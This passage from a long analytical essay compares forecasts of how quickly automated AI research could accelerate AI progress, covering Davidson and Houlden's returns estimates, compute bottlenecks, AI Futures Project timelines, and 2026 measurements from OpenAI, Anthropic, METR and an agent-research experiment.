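In a joint paper that Davidson and Eth also signed, Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill. The central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data favour acceleration but are far from conclusive. By the simple formula, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 72% as long if r is 1.9.

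These values resemble Davidson and Houlden's, but Chan and colleagues use them differently. Their 17-month path to a tenfold pace includes no initial jump, so the pace rises only because each doubling takes less time than the last.

This depends on λ as well as r. Ho and Whitfill's average for λ is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe if researchers get in each other's way. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

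The calculation also leaves out a shortage of compute for experiments. If labour has half the weight in research, as Davidson and Houlden assume, fixed compute lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r to between 0.6 and 0.95. Progress would then slow, unless gains missing from the estimates pushed r back above 1. The newer estimates therefore leave about as much uncertainty as the old ones.

### Are the ranges too narrow?

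Lukas Finnveden, who has written with Davidson on how small groups could use AI to seize power, thinks the limit could be much further away. He saw little reason for Davidson and Houlden to call their highest estimates extreme, since they were estimating what arbitrarily advanced technology could do. He pointed out that the cost of a transistor fell by a factor of about 10^8 between 1969 and 2005.

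Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than his range. He had estimated the gains beyond the brain mostly by asking people with relevant knowledge to guess. He reran the model with gains of up to 10^16 beyond human learning instead of 10^10. The probability of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the probability of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. The probability of fifteen years of progress in under four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. He thought the wider range was reasonable, though probably too high.

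So Finnveden has a good objection to the 20%, but it hardly affects the 60%, because three years of progress would usually end well short of any limit in the range. Software may also have less room to improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and found no clear example of a much larger gain. Many further improvements might require huge experiments, so r could fall below 1 long before software approached its limit. Forethought acknowledges that its assumption about how r falls could easily be very wrong in either direction.

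### Do experiments need ever more compute?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson counts a shortage of compute among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. If there were 900 times as much research labour but no extra chips, automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so more labour always helps, although each addition helps less. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps the pace of progress however many researchers there are, and if it is near zero, extra researchers add almost nothing.

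Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from data on AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, labour replaces compute easily, and an explosion looks possible. In another model, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and the elasticity is about zero. Their data on compute and wages were limited. These results differ so much that the answer depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are good enough.

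Eth and Davidson gave several reasons in their Forethought report to think that research might speed up even with limited compute. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could waste less compute, as Aschenbrenner also argued, and could concentrate on work that needs little of it, such as giving a model better tools. And as software becomes more efficient, an experiment of a given size needs less compute.

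The last reply is the weakest. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms also make large training runs more efficient. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, a company can't run any more experiments than before.

Davidson and Houlden reply that experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs have always been scarce, because companies used their extra chips to make those runs bigger, and software improved anyway. This is a good reason to think that progress would continue with a fixed number of chips, but a weaker reason to think that it would be eight times as fast with no more large experiments than before.

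Small experiments may also fail to show the value of some of the best ideas. Davidson and Tillman discussed on the Forethought podcast how the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs help mainly at large scale. An automated researcher limited to small experiments could test such an idea, see little benefit and drop it. Growing compute has also repeatedly given researchers new scales at which to look for ideas. Davidson and Houlden correct for this in their model by lowering r from 3 to 1.7. This is their largest reduction to r, but it relies on a single comparison of two estimates for image recognition.

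Data could also run short. Much past progress came from text already on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of it is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Davidson doesn't expect this to stop an explosion, because automated researchers could produce training data themselves. Patel doubted that they could replace human experts in that work.

### The time each generation takes

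Training a new model takes months, and even very good researchers can't use it before it is ready. This delay matters for the most extreme forecasts, in which capability heads towards infinity by a definite date. Many models predict this for any r above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that it can't happen if each trip around the feedback loop takes a fixed amount of time, however large the improvements become. The time per trip has to shrink towards zero. He also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential for ever without heading towards infinity by any particular date.

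Davidson and Houlden tried to account for training time. In one version of the model, whenever progress doubles in speed, the company uses one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of its training runs. The probability of three years of progress in one year was then 57%, and the probability of ten years in one was 19%, almost the same as before. But this version assumes that a company can keep shortening its runs.

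If training time couldn't be shortened, three years of progress in one might still be possible. With a new model every three months, each would have to bring nine months' worth of progress at the old pace. Ten years in one would need two and a half years' worth from each model, which is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and the models just before o3. A fixed training time would therefore be a much bigger problem for the 20% forecast of ten years in one than for the 60% forecast of three.

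### Davidson's update in November 2026

Davidson has since become more confident that AI progress will accelerate, but hasn't published new probabilities. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he responds to the METR investigation that estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its former pace. He considers the findings strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

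AI capabilities had risen by about two years' worth of progress on a standard index, and useful research labour had grown far more than Davidson expected from that. He now thinks this part of the feedback loop, in which better AI adds research labour, is much stronger than he used to. He also thinks research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had assumed, since some of the recent acceleration seems to have had causes other than AI.

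Davidson changed his mind least about compute. Anthropic sped up even though its training compute was growing no faster than before, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. But he takes that view less seriously than the possibility that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace is too small to test that. A cap at five times today's pace, for example, would allow three years of progress in one, but not ten.

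METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the following twelve months. Davidson gives this only a little weight, because METR wasn't confident and Anthropic had removed the analysis of several bottlenecks from the published report. He concludes that whether progress will keep accelerating "could still go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects automated research to make AI progress much faster than it is now.

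## Forecasts given as dates and gaps: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and Alexander

Davidson's 60% applies no matter when AI takes over the research, so he doesn't have to predict a date. Other forecasters estimate when AI will reach each of several milestones. The shorter the gaps between their dates, the more acceleration they expect.

The best known of these forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI's policy team in 2024. Lifland joined it as the top-ranked forecaster in RAND's forecasting initiative. In 2025 they and three co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile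 fast case, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any mental work) was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 when it published. Lifland's median for the automation of coding alone was 2030.

### Why the second model was slower

The model behind AI 2027 started with an estimate of how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by the speed-up AI would provide. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland gave an example with rough figures. If people would need three years to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher, and the coder made research five times as fast, the step would take about seven months.

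The AI Futures Project replaced that model in December 2025. With Lifland's median values, the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding. The first model assumed that AI which doubled the speed of research would keep progress at twice the speed indefinitely, even though ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help over the next few years. Two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, had pointed out problems with the first model.

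The other three years came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of how AI's coding skills would grow, from slower growth in compute and staff, and from including the compute that experiments need, which the first model had left out.

### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

The second model treats coding and research taste separately even after AI has automated both. Better coding soon runs into limits, because a company that can write any program instantly still has to choose its experiments and wait for chips to run them. Lifland recalled that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast. If better taste lets AI choose experiments that are five times as informative, the company learns five times as much from the same chips. Lifland therefore expects better taste to account for most of the speedup in any very fast takeoff.

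The feedback loop has three steps. Better taste adds more each month to the company's stock of research, the larger stock makes software more efficient, and more efficient software produces AI with better taste. Two numbers decide whether the loop speeds up:

- M measures how much taste improves. When software becomes ten times as efficient, research goes 10^M times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Davidson and Houlden's equation. To make software ten times as efficient, the company needs 10^β times as large a stock of research.

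Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. Suppose β is 1, so that each tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten times as much research as the one before. If M is 0.8, each gain makes research 6.3 times as fast, so the next gain takes about 1.6 times as long. If M is 1.2, each gain makes research about 16 times as fast, so the next gain takes about 0.63 times as long.

The model's median case resembles the first example. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only source of improvement. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 under Davidson's simple formula. He and Houlden chose 1.2 as their middle value, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Davidson's r also counts the gain from running more copies of the AI.

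The range around that median is wide. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Progress can also be rapid without faster doublings, because in the model the company can keep adding chips and better coding also helps.

The evidence for M, the part of the model that matters most for a fast takeoff, is thin. The project surveyed people about how much more the best researchers at AI companies get out of an experiment than typical ones do, and in 2026 its forecasters put the ratio at about four. It then looked at how quickly AI had gone from ordinary to outstanding human performance in other fields, and assumed that research taste would improve at a similar pace. Lifland said that nobody had publicly studied how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

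### How long each man expects the passage to take

Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, and that his 80th percentile was ten years or perhaps a bit more. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, where "much better" means that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human.

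The interview came out in August, but he recorded it before the project's April 2026 update. At the time of recording, his median dates were 2032 for Automated Coder, 2035 for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually everything, and 2036 for superintelligence. The first two dates are three years apart, but his median for the step between them was about 1.25 years, for the reason explained with Greenblatt's forecasts.

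Kokotajlo drew his distribution for the passage by eye in December 2025 and gave no percentages in the text. He started from the model's results with his own inputs and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. His dates suggest a short passage, since his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was one year after his median for Automated Coder.

The two men also adjust the model for things it leaves out. Lifland expects AI to speed up chip design and production, and the wider economy, so he forecasts a faster transition than the model does. Brendan Halstead, who joined them as a forecaster in August 2026, adjusted it in both directions. In three-quarters of his simulations, he capped the time from Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at ten, five or two years, because automated chip production would make a very long gap unlikely. In a quarter of them, he set a minimum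 of six months, in case real research contains slow steps that nobody has thought to model.

In the model, a fast takeoff is more likely if the Automated Coder arrives early. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the AI 2027 model's median case, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the same assumptions make AI more useful both before and after the coder arrives. Greenblatt also expects early automation to bring faster progress. Kokotajlo is unsure, because he suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, since companies would have accumulated enormous numbers of chips by then.

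### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The project has published its forecasts several times, but not always for the same milestone.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, with AI 2027 | AGI: median 2028 | Superhuman coder: median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: median late 2029 | Automated Coder: median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: median mid-2028 | Automated Coder: median mid-2030 |
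| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's late-2029 median comes from the project's April retrospective. In December he had put it at 2030, after adding a year to his model's result out of caution. His range was very wide, with a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

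Most of the changes in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came from METR's time horizon. The two forecasters shortened their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in one case and 4.5 in the other. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on a new judgment about what the job requires and not on a measurement. If the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by six or seven months.

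The forecasters also cited sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner than they did, so their forecasts are not fully independent of the company forecasts. If Anthropic's staff are too optimistic, their optimism has made the AI Futures Project's dates somewhat earlier.

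### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The time horizon is hard to use as a guide because nobody knows how long it would need to be. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether AI would need to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability or tasks that take a century. The two are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at one doubling every four months.

The dates also depend on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each doubling to be easier than the last, partly because an AI that can already plan and correct itself through a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one. When Kokotajlo assumed a steady rate of doubling instead and kept his other inputs, his model's date for Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a steady doubling about every four months, which is the recent pace, the date was 2030.

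Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they look at how quickly the amount above 1 is doubling:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Here U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U_now, 20 for U_AC and five months for the doubling time. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

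This method's result depends much less on the final threshold than the time-horizon method's does. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 would make the date less than four months later, so today's uplift matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With that value as the starting point, the same formula gives the spring of 2030.

The growth rate of uplift is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 the following April, which implies a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. The two survey figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median from heavy users of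 Claude Code and the second is an average from a different group. If staff consistently exaggerated uplift, this would have little effect on the estimated growth rate, but it would make the estimate of current uplift too high.

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each forecaster guessed what a company's revenue would be when it reached Automated Coder. This is the least direct method, because revenue also depends on prices and how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

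All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admitted they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

Kokotajlo also checked progress against AI 2027. In August the project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo set his forecast a month earlier than his model's date. Lifland chose a later date than the model's because data might run short and the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found. He had done the same in 2025, when the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder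 and he chose 2030. He now thinks the later date was better. Halstead thought the model's results were overconfident and lowered its probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The August update also changed the takeoff forecasts. The earlier forecasting model assumed that AI benefited from a better algorithm as soon as researchers found it. The updated one assumes that the company has to train a new AI model first, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden found that training time had almost no such effect, because they assumed companies could keep shortening their training runs.

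Early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests research taste, had the opposite effect. They suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 had matched human experts at the kind of judgments a test can score, and Lifland responded by assuming that taste improves somewhat faster. The results begin to address the forecasting model's largest weakness, but the tests leave out research choices whose value becomes clear only months later.

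### The move to 2027

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed the project's forecasts much more, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. By their calculation, the part of the acceleration that came from AI was five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments chose to slow down substantially.

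This was a change of a year or more for Kokotajlo and a much larger one for Lifland. In April, Lifland gave even odds that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2030. By November, he thought a more advanced milestone would probably arrive about three years earlier than that date.

A single report can justify such a large change if it directly measures what the forecasters had been guessing. In August, Kokotajlo had to estimate uplift from staff surveys and other people's impressions. METR had investigated one company's progress in detail, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. But METR's range for the acceleration was wide, and at the low end progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI's share were also 80% there, AI alone would have sped up progress only about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be far weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they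 thought the news was urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

A company reaches their milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A mixed team could still be considerably better than either, so the forecast for 2027 doesn't imply that AI would pass Greenblatt's 5% test for full automation that year.

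Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion from the METR report. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He listed ways the extrapolation could fail, including mistaken estimates, bottlenecks that have not yet appeared and the companies deciding to stop.

The project's dates have moved earlier three times in a row since December 2025. If forecasters are using all the evidence they have, the direction of their next change should be hard to predict, so this run may mean that they keep reacting too little to fast progress. Three changes are too few to show this, especially since the change before them was towards later dates. But the changes are large enough to show that a median alone gives little information. In January 2026 Lifland's date was early 2032, and before the end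 of the year he was predicting something more advanced for 2027.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland (2026) published the AI Futures Project's response the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The project's modelling suggested that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

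The effect is probably so small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies aren't waiting. Discoveries made during the six weeks can go into the postponed model, which should make it somewhat better than it would have been. The announcement therefore gives little reason to change the forecast for 2027.

Lifland called the delay a step in the right direction but wants a much longer one. He thinks making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would like companies to pause AI R&D as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate the agreement. His forecast assumes no such pause, so if one happened, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

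### Ajeya Cotra: research parity in early 2030

Cotra, whose scheme of adequacy, parity and supremacy appeared earlier, now works at METR. In 2026 she gave median dates of early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which covers making AI as a whole, including the hardware it runs on.

It makes sense for production to come later because building chip factories and power supplies takes physical work that a better language model can't do alone. In the roughly two and a half years between her two medians, AI could be contributing more than people to research while people still did most of the work of supplying chips. Any great acceleration in that period would have to come mainly from software.

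Cotra forecasts by starting from a measured trend, allowing for signs that it is changing, and stating a range. In January 2026 the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. On the long-run trend, that length would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

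Within two months, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after the release of the model with the five-hour horizon. Even if growth then fell back to its slower long-run rate, the horizon would reach about 35 to 40 hours by December, close to the top of her range.

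She didn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had estimated, not measured, how long a person would need. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, which would be hardly any improvement on the old model, to 66 hours, which would already exceed her 80th percentile for the end of the year.

Lifland and Greenblatt also found coding agents in early 2026 better than they expected. But the fact that she underestimated coding progress is only indirect evidence that her date for research parity is too late. Her early-2030 median leaves almost four years for AI to acquire the other skills that research requires. If those skills improve more slowly than coding, as Greenblatt believes, her time-horizon forecast could be off several-fold and her parity date could still be roughly right.

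### Scott Alexander: an even chance of four years or less

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts his own probability of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then forecasts how long after AGI several further changes would happen.

| Change after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
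|---|---|---|---|
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No figure |

Alexander's argument for the first row is that AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and the smaller distance from expert to genius should take less time. In chess and Go, programs went from first beating professionals to beating every human player in only a few years. The argument is reasonable for games, where a program can practise against itself and the winner is always clear. Alexander accepts that progress might slow above the human level in other fields, because there is less to learn from. An AI might also beat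 experts through a few extraordinary strengths while still making foolish mistakes that a genius would avoid.

The 25% chance of less than a year is not a probability of runaway self-improvement. If AI were already close to the top geniuses when it reached AGI, it could pass them quickly at today's pace of progress. AI research could also accelerate greatly while AI remained mediocre at other tasks, such as composing music.

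Alexander lists self-improvement as a reason to expect shorter waits, but calls it one of the largest gaps in his thinking. "I don't know how fast RSI [recursive self-improvement] will progress," he writes, and he doubts anyone else does. Progress depends on both talent and compute, and nobody has seen what happens when talent far exceeds compute. In his view, self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of chips or become almost instantaneous. That uncertainty helps explain why he gives substantial probability both to waits of less than one year and to waits of more than ten.

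Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates. Where its members disagree, he sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, for three reasons. He agrees with Lifland more often in conversation. Kokotajlo's dates seem to him to depend on a long argument for why limited compute won't slow research, and he can't follow all of it. He also feels safer staying closer to conventional opinion, though he calls this cowardly.

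Only the second reason concerns how AI research works, and it involves the same dispute about compute that divides economists' estimates. Since Alexander borrows much of his view from Lifland, his median adds little independent support to Lifland's. Alexander wrote when Lifland's dates were well into the 2030s. Lifland now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so agreeing with him would no longer mean choosing a late date.

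Alexander also expects a slower transition than Lifland does. Lifland's median is two years from Automated Coder, which he expects before AGI, to AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything. Alexander's four years start later and end at a less demanding milestone. In the future Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, but AI capable of a century's progress in a year doesn't follow until the late 2030s.

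## Measurements that bear on the forecasts

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does, and independent researchers began testing AI agents on research questions that people had only just answered. The companies' figures mostly support early dates for full automation. The independent tests are a reason to expect it later, because the agents did the engineering well but the research badly.

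### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
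|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If the odds of success kept rising at the same rate, the agents would complete about 87% of the tasks in both groups by December 2027. That trend supports Clark's 60% estimate, since AI would then have a year to get good at longer projects before his deadline.

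The current level is less favourable to Greenblatt's forecast. Agents still fail or need help on slightly more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so they probably succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours. Early in the year, METR had already estimated that length at about 12 hours on its own test tasks. Some of the difference comes from what each organisation counts as success, because an agent that needs one hint has not finished unaided. But real work also involves vague goals and large existing codebases. Greenblatt had halved METR's figures to allow for this, but judging by OpenAI's numbers, he may not have reduced them enough.

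Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second figure is a little surprising given Greenblatt's distinction between work that is easy and hard to check, because a computer can check whether such code is fast and gives the right output. Perhaps the code is so intricate that passing the obvious tests isn't enough. A company still needs its staff while agents fail at three-quarters of the tasks in an essential part of the work.

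OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which jobs suit agents and stop giving them the others. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's earlier charts, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. For example, if 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 20 fail and 40 are unclear, such a chart would show 67% success, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

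Researchers find the agents useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000. The agents cost OpenAI less than list price, and heavy spending doesn't prove that research is moving faster. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also added computing power, so The Rundown AI could not say how much of the increase came from agents.

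### Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26%

Anthropic's best-known figure, the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, rose much faster, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues take these numbers from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September report by Favaro and Wright of Anthropic.

This supports the forecasters with the earliest dates, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, because it concerns a company's actual work rather than a benchmark. The strength of that support is harder to judge. If the odds rose as fast over the next five months, the share would pass 90% in January 2027. But a share that starts at 1% can make a one-time jump when people change how they work, for instance by letting agents run overnight.

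AI's share could also have reached 26% without people doing any less work. Suppose people and AI working closely together used to complete 99 units of work, and AI by itself completed one. If the 99 units stay the same and AI now completes 35 by itself, its share is 26%. The extra 34 units might be valuable experiments, or charts too unimportant for anyone to have made by hand.

Even if AI had taken over 26% of the old work and did it instantly, while the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. People at Anthropic also still do the high-level supervision. Greenblatt's test for full automation is to ask what would happen if those people left too, and the figure doesn't measure that.

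### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, a finding that Lifland, Davidson and Patel all cited. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

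The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

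If progress has become only 1.4 times as fast overall, that would weaken Lifland and colleagues' case for 2027. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's April formula, a company would get that speedup if its staff worked twice as fast.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Automated engineering should raise scores on these tasks first, because a company can generate and check thousands of such practice problems. The doubling is therefore stronger evidence for an early Automated Coder, or for faster progress in general, than for AI that needs no human researchers.

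Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's judgment still deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, but readers have little evidence to check it against.

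### Two research questions, two rejections

Outside the companies, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the part of AI research that benchmarks leave out. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. Researchers from the original teams, who had spent months on the same problems, graded the results as they would a conference submission.

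One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has drifted away from what the model can handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credit for experiments, and full internet access.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Yet the agents did all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions before the results came in. Nine of the eleven who answered the question on engineering thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators were a little too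 hopeful about the research, with a median estimate of 30% for a weak accept or better.

The agents began well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested each one on small, artificial datasets, saw a weak result and gave it up. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build couldn't work. David Africa, who graded the first paper, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

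More money or time would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also got good criticism from an AI reviewer that used the conference's own form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

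Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They reran the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and it failed in similar ways, though it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. They could not properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities at frontier AI research.

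The results are the strongest evidence against the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which would require AI to go from clear rejections to outperforming a team of the world's best researchers in about a year and a half. They are weaker evidence against Clark's forecast, because he doesn't think a model needs much originality to build its successor. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions and how much on raising a known score.

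Chan and colleagues mention a more favourable case, in which an automated system wrote a paper good enough for a workshop at a top conference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because acceptance depends partly on who reviews the paper, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

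### Inventing a training method

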